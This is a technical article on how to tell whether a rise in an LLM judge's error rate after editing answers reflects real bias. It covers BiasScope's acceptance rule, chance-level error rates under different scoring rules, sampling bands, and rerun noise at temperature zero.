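# When does a rise in an LLM judge's error rate show a real bias? Chance levels, thresholds and sample sizes

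## How the error-rate test for judge bias works

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other language models. Researchers and companies use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. The judges rank competing models, filter training data for new models, and supply the reward in some training schemes. They work in one of two modes, which *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026) calls pointwise and pairwise. A pointwise judge scores a single answer, while a pairwise judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or sometimes declares a tie.

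Pairwise judging is easy to check because testers can collect pairs in which they already know which answer is better. The better answer is usually called the chosen answer, and the worse one the rejected answer. The judge doesn't see these labels. Its error rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the rejected answer.

A judge can have a high error rate without being biased. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines bias as a judge's "systematic, non-random tendencies" when it evaluates answers. Suppose two judges each get 40 pairs out of 100 wrong. The first judge's errors follow no pattern, while the second's fall almost entirely on pairs where the rejected answer is the longer one. Only the second judge is biased. Scattered errors make a ranking of models less precise, but a preference for length consistently favors the wordier model, however many questions the ranking uses.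 Judges may also be biased by an answer's position (first or second), a citation attached to it, its emotional tone, or whether they wrote it themselves.

### One pair, before and after an edit

To find out whether a judge has such a tendency, researchers change one answer and check whether the verdict changes. Suppose the question is what an 80-euro coat costs after a 25 percent reduction. The chosen answer is "25 percent of 80 is 20, so the coat costs 60 euros." The rejected answer is "Take 25 off 80. The coat costs 55 euros." The tester suspects that the judge favors long answers, so they pad the rejected one without correcting its mistake or adding another: "We begin with the original price, which is 80 euros, and then apply the reduction. Taking 25 off 80 leaves 55. After the reduction, the coat therefore costs 55 euros."

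If the judge picked the 60-euro answer before the edit and picks the 55-euro answer after it, its verdict has gone from right to wrong, which is a harmful flip. A verdict can also go from wrong to right, which is a helpful flip, or stay the same. One flip is weak evidence of bias, since the judge may have been almost equally likely to pick either answer all along. So the tester repeats the exercise on many pairs. Say there are 100 pairs, with 30 errors before the edit. After the edit, there are 12 harmful flips and 5 helpful ones, which leaves 37 errors. The error rate has risen from 30 to 37 percent, a gap of 7 percentage points. The tester then has to decide whether a gap of that size shows a bias.

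### BiasScope's rule

Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to automate both guessing at biases and checking them. To generate the guesses, a second, larger model called the teacher (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the main experiments) rewrites rejected answers from the RewardBench dataset so that they display already known biases. The judge then picks the better answer in each rewritten pair and explains its choice. The teacher reads the explanations for the wrong choices, proposes a name and definition for any tendency that seems to lie behind them, and merges near-duplicates to produce a list of candidate biases. One published example is "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information.

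The checking half uses a separate validation set. For each candidate bias, the teacher rewrites every rejected answer in the set so that it displays the suspected feature, and leaves the chosen answers alone. Lai and colleagues instruct it to keep the final answer identical word for word, and to keep the length about the same unless the bias is itself about length. The judge rules on the original pairs and on the edited ones, and has to name a winner each time. To limit the effect of position, the experimenters swap the order of the two answers in randomly selected pairs. They then compute the error rate on each version of the set. With H pairs in a set D,

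Err(D) = (number of pairs in D on which the judge picks the rejected answer) ÷ H

and, writing D_b for the same set after the edit for candidate bias b, they accept the candidate when

Err(D_b) > Err(D).

The rule has no minimum gap and no statistical test, although Lai and colleagues speak of assessing a candidate's "significance" when they introduce the step. On a validation set of 620 pairs, one additional wrong verdict, or 0.16 of a percentage point, is enough for a candidate to be accepted. Accepted biases join the library, and the cycle starts again, for at most four rounds.

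### Why the labels have to be objective

BiasScope uses all 620 answer pairs in JudgeBench as its validation set. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built JudgeBench from hard questions with checkable solutions: college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had one strong model answer each question several times, graded the answers automatically, and kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Both answers in a pair therefore come from the same model and are similar in style, which removes an easy cue for the judge. GPT-4o wrote the answers for 350 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those for the other 270. Together, the two parts contain 308 pairs on general knowledge, 149 on reasoning, 90 on mathematics and 73 on coding.

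Many other test sets take their labels from people's preferences. Tan and colleagues object that on difficult questions human raters can wrongly prefer an answer because it sounds more plausible or is longer. A judge with the same weakness would agree with the labels and look accurate. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much labels can vary with their source. Wordier answers tend to be labelled "preferred" in the preference dataset Nectar, while less wordy answers tend to be preferred in another set, PPE Best-of-K.

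Labels based on taste have a second problem. If the rejected answer is a thin but usable recipe and the edit adds detail, the edited recipe may now be better than the preferred answer, and a judge that switches to it has made no mistake. Labels based on correctness protect against this, because a wrong sum stays wrong in any style. The protection is only partial in BiasScope, because the judge is told to choose the "more helpful/accurate" answer, while the labels record only correctness. A judge could in principle follow its instructions and still prefer a wrong answer for its helpful explanation.

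### Where the idea came from

BiasScope takes its criterion from the CALM framework, which Ye, Wang and colleagues designed to measure twelve known biases (*Justice or Prejudice?*, 2024). They cite earlier experiments in which fabricated citations disrupted the accuracy of LLM judges. One of CALM's examples asks for the dot product of two vectors. Both answers correctly give 11, but the second explains it less well. Another model then adds chatty filler or a made-up textbook reference to the second answer. An unbiased judge should still prefer the first.

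Ye and colleagues collect three verdicts on each item: one on the original pair, one on the same pair sent again unchanged, and one on the edited pair. They compute two rates from these verdicts.

- The robustness rate is the share of items on which the verdict after the edit equals the original verdict.
- The consistency rate is the share on which the verdict on the unchanged repeat equals the original verdict.

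Two further measures use the labels. Original accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label before the change, and hacked accuracy is the share that match it afterwards. Ye and colleagues introduced these measures only to test whether asking the judge to reason step by step alters its accuracy. The conference version, *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), calls hacked accuracy "CoT accuracy", after chain of thought. But BiasScope's test can be calculated from the same two measures. When every verdict names a winner, the error rate is one minus accuracy, so BiasScope's gap is original accuracy minus hacked accuracy.

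The gap is easy to confuse with the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Any changed verdict lowers the robustness rate, whatever the direction of the change, so calculating it requires no labels. The gap is the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones, per 100 verdicts. In the invented example above, 17 of 100 verdicts changed, so the robustness rate is 0.83, while the gap is 7 points. If there were 12 harmful and 12 helpful flips, the robustness rate would be 0.76 and the gap would be zero. With 7 harmful flips and no helpful ones, the robustness rate would be 0.93 and the gap would again be 7 points.

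Each measure therefore misses something. Most of the judges in CALM disliked emotional language. If the rejected answer is made emotional, a judge with this dislike may err less often than before. Its robustness rate falls, which is a fair warning, but its gap is negative, so BiasScope's rule discards the candidate even though the judge's tendency is systematic. The robustness rate cannot separate a judge that the edit has swayed from one that is unsteady. When Ye and colleagues put the names of well-known models on the answers, GPT-4-Turbo had a robustness rate of 0.858. Its consistency rate on the same kind of data, with no edit, was 0.856. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran CALM's tests on newer judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They conclude that the robustness rate alone "mixes bias with chance", and subtract it from the consistency rate. For GPT-4-Turbo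 and the model names, the difference is −0.002, which is practically zero.

### What BiasScope found

Lai and colleagues ran the procedure on seven judges. The third and fourth columns below give error rates on JudgeBench in percent, with the fourth averaged over all the biases accepted for each judge.

| Judge | Accepted biases | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
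| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6 | 53.1 | +4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 19 | 45.3 | 50.7 | +5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9 | 51.2 | +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4 | 48.1 | +4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7 | 52.5 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7 | 47.8 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9 | 42.7 | +5.8 |

Each judge has between 14 and 48 accepted biases, and the error-rate gap averages 6.9 points. The average had to be positive because the rule had already removed every candidate for which the error rate did not rise. But it would not be as large as 6.9 points if each accepted bias came from a single verdict that changed by chance.

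All seven judges are small open models released in 2024 and 2025, with roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Lai and colleagues chose them because the full procedure would have cost too much on commercial models. They are weak judges by current standards, and some were weak for their time. On the same original pairs, Lai and colleagues measured an error rate of 11.9 percent for the commercial model Doubao-Seed-1.6. Better judges also tend to be harder to sway. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed 32 percent of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, and between 12 and 15 percent for the much stronger MiniMax models. Stronger judges can still be swayed, however, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as highly susceptible to several biases. The seven gaps in the table are thus poor estimates for a judge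 that someone would use today, but the test that produced them works the same way on any judge.

### What else could raise the error rate

A preference for the added feature would push the error rate up. So would several other things, and BiasScope's rule treats them all alike.

One is rerun noise, the changes in verdict when the same judge sees the same pair again. Casu and colleagues sent 438 pairs to Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time under identical conditions, with settings that allowed randomness in the output, and got a different verdict on 116 of them. Lai and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next word. This should remove most of the noise, but the error rate of Qwen3-8B on the unedited pairs still varied between 36.6 and 37.1 percent over the four rounds.

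The result also depends on which pairs happened to end up in the validation set. An edit will help even a perfectly repeatable judge on some pairs and hurt it on others, and another 620 questions would give a different balance. As an illustration that is not from BiasScope, suppose an edit has no systematic effect but flips 60 verdicts, each independently and with equal chances of being harmful or helpful. Harmful flips will outnumber helpful ones about 45 percent of the time, and each time the bare rule will accept a bias that does not exist.

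The edit may also change more than the tester intended. A rewriting model can fix a faulty step, clean up the formatting or add length while it adds the suspected feature. BiasScope encourages such changes by asking the teacher model for "clarity, logical flow, persuasiveness" whatever the bias under test. A judge that wrongly prefers the edited answer may therefore be reacting to better prose.

The error rate may also rise without the judge having acquired any preference. If the edited answer is harder to tell from the correct one, the judge's choices become closer to guesses, and a judge that used to be right more than half the time will make more errors. The table gives some reason to take this explanation seriously, because after the edits six of the seven error rates are within about three points of 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

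The last rival explanation is selection. BiasScope proposes many candidate biases for each judge and keeps those for which the error rate rose. The more candidates it tries, the more will pass by chance. Chance increases in the error rate also help candidates pass, so the measured gaps for those that pass will on average be larger than the true gaps.

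## Fix the chance level before testing

To interpret a rise in a judge's error rate, testers first need to know how far the original rate was from the rate that guessing would produce. In a forced choice between two answers, a judge that tosses a fair coin for every verdict has an expected error rate of 50 percent, because half of its tosses pick the rejected answer. Lai and colleagues note this chance level beside their results. *RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark whose swapping procedure they follow, also lists a random judge at 50.0.

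### How the scoring rule moves the chance level

When only one of four answers is correct, a random pick is wrong 75 percent of the time. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses this format, so its random baseline is 25 percent accuracy. A tie option also raises the chance level. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) assumes that a guesser picks each of the three verdicts equally often, so the guesser is wrong two times in three.

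Judges often favor an answer for its position, so many testers show them each pair in both orders. The chance error rate then depends on how the two verdicts are scored. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better answer both times. A judge that flips a coin does so with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so its error rate is 75 percent. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) treats a split verdict as a tie and gives each answer half a point. The same judge then makes a full error on a quarter of the pairs and half an error on half of them, so its error rate is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, or 50 percent.

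Confusing these levels can make a judge look worse than it is. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues count split verdicts as wrong. A coin-flipper would score 25 percent under that rule, but they compare the results with a random baseline of 50 percent. They therefore conclude that GPT-4o with a simple prompt, at 50.9 percent accuracy, did no better than guessing. LLaMA-3.1-8B had an error rate of 59.1 percent in their evaluation and 41.7 percent in BiasScope, which used more pairs and a different prompt. Both figures are better than chance, because the first should be compared with a chance error rate of 75 percent (or 67 percent, if the judge guesses among three verdicts including a tie).

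Counting unreadable verdicts as errors also raises the chance level. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judges in seven languages, counts them this way, and could extract only 73 percent of the expected verdicts from Qwen2.5-7B. In a forced choice between two options, a judge that flipped a coin and gave readable verdicts 73 percent of the time would have an error rate of 63 percent rather than 50 percent.

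### An error rate of 50 percent does not prove guessing

Now take a judge that picks the first slot with probability p, whatever the answers contain. If the chosen answer comes first in a share q of the pairs, then

error rate = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

When positions are balanced, q is 1/2 and the error rate is 50 percent for every value of p, so a judge that always picks the first answer has the same error rate as one that flips a coin. When the correct answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer makes no errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its benchmark had this flaw, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect. If the judge has to be right in both orders, the error rate is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 75 percent for a judge that flips a coin, 91 percent for one that picks the first answer nine times in ten,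 and 100 percent for one that always picks it.

A third kind of judge may choose by a feature unrelated to correctness and pick the same answer whichever order the answers appear in. The table gives the expected error rate, in percent, for all three kinds of judge.

| Scoring rule | Tosses a coin for each verdict | Always picks the first slot | Follows an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one order, positions balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 |
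| Two answers, both orders must be right | 75 | 100 | 50 |
| Two answers, both orders, split counts half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Four answers, one order, positions balanced | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Real judges show traces of all three. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave judges pairs of very similar answers, and Claude-v1 favored the first in 75 percent of cases. In *PRIMEAPE*, two models that are also BiasScope judges often picked the first slot in both orders, Qwen2.5-7B in 45.7 percent of comparisons and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 34.0 percent, while GPT-5 did so in 1.0 percent. Some recent judges are still unsteady. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges under forced choice picked the same slot in both orders for between 24 and 53 percent of pairs, and a coin-flipper would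 do so for 50 percent. By contrast, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that reversing the order changed only 0.9 percent of GPT-6's verdicts on JudgeBench.

Inconsistency can even exceed what guessing would produce. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2 percent of reversed pairs. *mimeo* (2026) points out that 50 percent is the wrong chance level if a judge can declare ties. A guesser that calls a tie with probability t, and otherwise picks either answer equally often, is consistent with probability t² + (1 − t)²/2. This is lowest at t = 1/3, where the guesser is inconsistent two times in three. Llama3-8B-Instruct's rate is higher than even this maximum, so position must have affected many of its verdicts.

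Qwen3-1.7B looks more like the third kind. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that its accuracy on LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial pairs, was 46.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 41.6 to 51.1. That interval includes 50 percent, so on accuracy alone the model could be guessing. But only 32 percent of its verdicts changed when the answers were swapped, well below the 50 percent expected from coin flips. So on many pairs, its verdict depended on something in the answers other than correctness.

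A simple way to check for slot preference is to compute the error rate separately for pairs with the chosen answer first and pairs with it second. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical proofs, RISE-Judge-7B was right 33.2 percent of the time when the correct proof came first and 58.4 percent when it came second. The average, 45.8 percent, looks close to guessing, but the difference between the two orders shows a preference for the second slot.

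### Random swapping or both orders

Zheng and colleagues describe two remedies for position effects. The conservative one is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts agree. The other is to assign positions at random, which they say can work at large scale. Random assignment, which Lai and colleagues use, needs one verdict per pair instead of two and keeps the chance level at 50 percent, but it can't show which verdicts depended on position. Testers who judge both orders can keep the same chance level by counting a split verdict as half an error.

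Each pair must keep its answer order when the edited answer replaces the original. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists answer order among the settings that must stay fixed when measuring a judge's consistency, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose a judge always picks the first slot, and the tester draws a new random order for the edited version of 620 pairs. About 310 pairs change order, and the verdict flips on all of them, although the edit had no effect. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel on average, but the gap between the two error rates still has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the order is held constant, there are no flips and the gap is zero. Lai and colleagues fix their random seeds, which keeps the order constant as long as the same seed sets the swaps in both runs.

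### The sampling band around 50 percent

A judge that chooses by flipping a fair coin will rarely err on exactly half of the pairs. For n independent pairs, the standard deviation of its error rate is √(0.25/n), or 2.0 percentage points when n is 620. About 95 percent of such judges will have error rates within 1.96 standard deviations of the chance level, between 46.1 and 53.9 percent.

The binomial test expresses the same comparison as the probability that random guessing would produce an error count at least as far from n/2 as the judge's. InternLM3-8B's original error rate of 45.3 percent means about 281 errors in 620 pairs, 29 fewer than the 310 expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation. A result inside the band is harder to interpret, because the judge may be guessing,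 may be choosing by position, or may have a slight ability that 620 pairs are too few to detect.

### The weakest judge has the most accepted biases

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the only one of BiasScope's seven judges whose original error rate, 48.6 percent, falls inside the band. It made about 301 errors. Coin-flipping would produce 310 on average, and would land at least as far from that average about half the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B also has the most accepted biases, 48. Lai and colleagues observe that larger Qwen2.5 models have fewer accepted biases, and take this as a sign that stronger models evaluate more stably.

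Guessing could produce part of that pattern. If the original count stays at 301 and the judge answers every edited set by new coin tosses, an edit with no effect would pass the bare rule 75 percent of the time, because 301 is a little below the expected 310. This calculation is not from BiasScope.

A bias test on such a judge can reveal a preference over many pairs, but not from a single pair. If the judge tosses a new coin each time, a quarter of all pairs will show a harmful flip and another quarter a helpful one, even if the edit has no influence. If the added feature decides the verdict on a share s of the pairs and a coin decides the rest, the error rate is s + (1 − s)/2. With s at 20 percent, the error rate would be 60 percent, far above the band. A judge with low accuracy can still have strong preferences. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added meaningless padding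 to answers and reported a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the near-chance judge on LLMBar, and about 0.13 for the much more accurate MiniMax judges.

If Qwen2.5-1.5B chose between answers at random, the edited sets that passed the rule would have an average error rate of about 50.8 percent. The 48 accepted sets average 53.1 percent, which is more than chance explains. But the same teacher model wrote all the sets by rewriting the same 620 answers, so they are far from being 48 independent trials. Something they share, such as more polished prose, may make the judge more likely to choose them. I read this as weak evidence that the judge favors rewritten answers, and almost no evidence of 48 distinct biases.

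### Two cases in which the error rate fell

A judge's error rate can rise overall but fall in one of the four subject areas. Averaged over each judge's accepted biases, the error rate fell in two of the 28 combinations of judge and subject. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 54.5 to 54.1 percent on coding, and Mistral-7B from 47.7 to 47.3 percent on reasoning. Lai and colleagues explain that these tasks exceed the models' abilities, so the verdicts are essentially random, which weakens or masks the effect of the bias.

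The drops are too small to need an explanation, because 0.4 points is less than one verdict in both the set of 73 coding pairs and the set of 149 reasoning pairs.

Several other combinations that started near 50 percent moved a lot, although under this explanation they should hardly have moved. On coding, LLaMA-3.1-8B started at 52.4 percent and rose by 9.1 points, and Qwen2.5-7B started at 49.0 and rose by 7.3. Eleven combinations started within five points of 50 percent. Their average rise was 4.1 points, compared with 9.5 points for the other 17. So Lai and colleagues are right that the effect is smaller near 50 percent, but it doesn't disappear.

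Part of the difference arises because the eleven combinations started with a higher error rate. Suppose an edit makes the judge pick the rejected answer on a share s of the pairs, regardless of its earlier verdict. If the original error rate is e, some of those verdicts were already wrong, so the error rate rises by only s(1 − e). The 17 combinations started at 37 percent on average and the eleven at just under 50, so an edit that produces a rise of 9.5 points in the 17 would produce a rise of about 7.6 in the eleven. The remaining shortfall may come from differences between judges and subjects, or from edits that push judges towards guessing. Randomness in the original verdicts can shrink a gap, but it is not a reason to expect a negative one.

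### Which judges and subsets to admit

A simple rule is to run the error-rate test only when the judge's original error rate is below the band for that number of pairs. Applying this rule to BiasScope's seven judges gives the following result.

| Pairs | Number | Band (percent) | Judges below the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73 | 38.5–61.5 | 0 of 7 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 39.7–60.3 | 6 of 7 |
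| Reasoning | 149 | 42.0–58.0 | 3 of 7 |
| General knowledge | 308 | 44.4–55.6 | 3 of 7 |
| All | 620 | 46.1–53.9 | 6 of 7 |

No judge qualifies on coding alone, so testers should pool the coding pairs with others or collect more of them. Qwen2.5-1.5B only narrowly qualifies on mathematics, at 38.7 percent. A judge that chose answers by coin flip on four subsets would fall below at least one of the bands about 10 percent of the time.

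Other researchers already treat weak judges separately. *PRIMEAPE* repeats part of its length analysis without the three judges that returned the fewest readable verdicts. With all twelve judges, the preference for longer answers in Hindi was 2.8 points weaker than that of human raters, and without those three it was 0.4 points stronger. Bellibatlu and colleagues report results for judges that give the same verdict on fewer than 90 percent of repeated prompts, but draw no conclusions from them. They also warn that their filter uses a quantity that is also used to calculate the result. Filtering on the original error rate has the same problem, because it is one of the two rates compared to measure the gap. A judge admitted because it happened to make few errors will tend to show too large a rise, so testers should decide which judges to admit using pairs that they don't use to measure the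 gap.

Judges inside the band need a stricter criterion. A rise in their error rate counts as a sign of preference only if the rate after the edit is above the band, which on 620 pairs means at least 335 errors. Guessing doesn't explain an original error rate above the band either, and testers should first look for a cause in the labels or in how the pairs were selected. Lai and colleagues, for example, built the harder set JudgeBench-Pro from pairs that another judge had got wrong.

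## Measure how often the judge disagrees with itself

Some verdicts that flip after an edit would have flipped on a rerun without it, so testers need to know how many verdicts change when nothing is edited.

### Why noise persists at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, meaning the model picks the most likely token each time, so in theory the same input should produce the same output. Fixing the random seed has no effect, because greedy decoding makes no random draws.

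In practice, rounding can make a judge's output vary between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model computes its token probabilities from a huge number of such sums, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can decide which is more probable. In a case from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in one run and trailed it by 46.64 to 46.65 in another. After such a token the two texts diverge. A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict generates many tokens at which this can happen.

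Thinking Machines, an AI company, attributes the changing order mainly to batch size. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Another common explanation is that the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish at unpredictable times, but the company rejects this as the main cause because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives identical results to the last bit. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, that software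 took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy. They ran four models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, are also BiasScope judges. On 500 mathematics problems, their accuracy had standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.94 percentage points, respectively, in the common 16-bit number format BF16. In the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was practically zero for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.13 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, but runs took about twice the memory and computing time. Testers who run an open model themselves can use this format to remove most rerun noise, but users of a commercial service usually control neither the number format nor the batch size.

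### The drift in BiasScope's baseline

In BiasScope, the judge evaluates the unedited pairs again in every round. Lai and colleagues published Qwen3-8B's error rate for each round.

| Round | All pairs | Coding | General knowledge | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 35.1 |
| 3 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 27.9 | 36.7 |
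| 4 | 37.1 | 39.7 | 40.2 | 27.9 | 36.7 |

The overall rate moved by half a percentage point, or about three verdicts in 620. This is a net figure, so many more than three verdicts may have changed. For the same reason, the constant rates in coding and mathematics don't prove that every verdict there stayed the same.

The drift is small, but it would reverse one result. In the first round, "moral licensing" (letting good conduct excuse bad conduct) passed the test because the error rate rose from 36.7 to 37.1 percent. In the third and fourth rounds, Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 37.1 percent with no edit, and against that baseline moral licensing would have failed. "Stereotype bias", at 37.5 percent, would still have passed, by 0.4 points. For the other twelve accepted biases, the error rate was at least 3.8 points above the baseline of the same round, so a drift of this size can't explain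 them.

### From changed verdicts to a margin of error

To measure rerun noise, testers should send the unedited pairs to the judge at least twice and compute d, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes.

If only noise separates the two runs, each changed verdict is as likely to add an error as to remove one. With n pairs, dn verdicts change, and the sum of dn such steps up or down has a standard deviation of √(dn). Dividing by n turns this into the standard deviation of the gap:

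√(dn) ÷ n = √(d/n)

If 5 percent of the verdicts on 620 pairs (31 verdicts) change on a rerun, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.9 percentage points. Rerun noise alone will then produce a gap within 1.8 points of zero about 95 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other values of d.

| Share of verdicts that change (d) | Changed verdicts in 620 | Standard deviation of the gap (points) | 95 percent range (points) |
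|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |
| 5% | 31 | 0.9 | ±1.8 |
| 10% | 62 | 1.3 | ±2.5 |
| 25% | 155 | 2.0 | ±3.9 |
| 50% | 310 | 2.8 | ±5.6 |

The formula assumes that verdicts on different pairs change independently and that the edited pairs are as noisy as the originals. Testers can drop the second assumption by also judging the edited pairs twice and using the average of the two shares as d.

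One repeat is usually enough. If 31 of 620 verdicts change, the 95 percent interval for d runs from about 3.3 to 6.7 percent, which puts the standard deviation of the gap between 0.7 and 1.0 points. BiasScope's four baselines are much less informative. If we treat them as four independent runs with normally distributed error rates, they are compatible with any d from about 0.3 to 12 percent. Overall rates don't show which verdicts changed, and losing that information can make the estimate much noisier. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs in Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, an estimate of the noise from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the individual answers.

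Testers should also let the repeat differ from the first run in the same ways that the edited run will. Hardware and batch size affect the output, so a repeat on the same idle machine a minute later may match the first run perfectly and miss variation that affects the edited pairs, which run a week later on a busy machine. They should switch off reply caching too, because a stored reply makes every judge look stable.

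### Averaging removes only part of the noise

A gap can also come out differently because the testers happened to use one set of pairs and not another. Wang calls this data noise, and calls the variation between runs on the same questions prediction noise. Let A be 1 when a model answers a question correctly and 0 when it doesn't, with x standing for the question and ε for the chance events of a single run. By the law of total variance,

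Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A])

The left side is the total noise, the first term on the right is the data noise, and the second is the prediction noise. For a judge that errs on pair i with probability p_i, the prediction noise is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and the data noise is the variance of p_i across pairs. Two runs disagree on pair i with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so d is twice the judge's prediction noise.

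Averaging K verdicts on each pair divides the prediction noise by K. The data noise stays the same, because more verdicts on the same pairs contain no information about other pairs. Wang imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model always gets the same 50 right and another the same 52. Repeating the test wouldn't change these scores, but each has a standard deviation of 5 across different sets of 100 questions, so the first model could easily score higher on another set.

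How much averaging can help depends on the test. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang reports how large the difference between two typical models must be to be significant at the 5 percent level, assuming an accuracy of about 50 percent.

| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 4 | 8 |
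| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over repeats | 1–2 | 2–4 |

A paired comparison matches results question by question, like the paired test of a judge's verdicts before and after an edit. It takes both pairing and averaging to reduce the detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

A judge under greedy decoding will probably gain less from averaging. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2. In a bias test, you can estimate how much each contributes by counting the verdicts that change after an edit and those that change in a plain repeat. Suppose, as an invented example, that these are 15 percent and 5 percent of verdicts. If the gap is small, the total variance per pair is about 0.15, of which prediction noise contributes 0.05. On 620 pairs, the gap has a standard deviation of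 1.6 points with one verdict per pair, and averaging unlimited repeats would lower it only to 1.3. The calculation follows Wang's formulas.

The uncertainty of a gap is therefore at least √(d/n). Wang criticizes the benchmark Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone, and a bias test that compared the gap only with rerun noise would make the same mistake.

### Subtracting the judge's own inconsistency

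In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a repeat run as the baseline for a different bias. They reversed a scoring guide's scale, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, to test whether judges that score single answers follow the guide's descriptions or its numbers. A judge that follows the descriptions should give a different number but the same assessment.

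Each judge scored every answer three times at temperature zero: on the normal scale, on the reversed scale, and on the normal scale again. Kim and colleagues converted each reversed score s back to the normal scale, as 6 − s on a five-point scale and 11 − s on a ten-point one. They then computed two rates of exact agreement and the difference between them:

- A_flip is the share of items on which the first normal score equals the converted reversed score.
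- A_floor is the share on which the two normal scores are equal.
- The deficit is Δ = A_floor − A_flip.

Lukassen and colleagues make the same kind of subtraction with CALM's consistency and robustness rates.

The experiment covered seven judges on five benchmarks, or 35 configurations. Self-agreement (A_floor) ranged from 0.643, for Qwen3.5-27B on the ten-point scale of MT-Bench, to 0.977, for Gemma-4-31B on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. In the lowest case, more than a third of the scores changed in a plain repeat at temperature zero, although exact agreement is harder on a ten-point scale than on a five-point one. The deficit was positive in 34 configurations and zero in the other. It exceeded a tolerance of 0.02 in 30 configurations, and in 25 of these the 95 percent interval lay above zero.

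Kim and colleagues describe the tolerance as calibrated to the disagreement between two identical passes, but they show no calculation that leads to 0.02. Disagreement in their own data ranged from 2.3 to 35.7 percent, so 0.02 can't be the typical value. In their appendix, they also call it a practical reference and not a statistical threshold, which is more defensible. The tolerance is also fixed regardless of sample size, so it amounts to about 12 scores in 620 but only about one in 60.

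Three of the 35 configurations show why the repeat is necessary.

| Judge and benchmark | A_flip | A_floor | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, SummEval | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4, SummEval | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |
| gpt-5.4, JudgeBench | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.000 |

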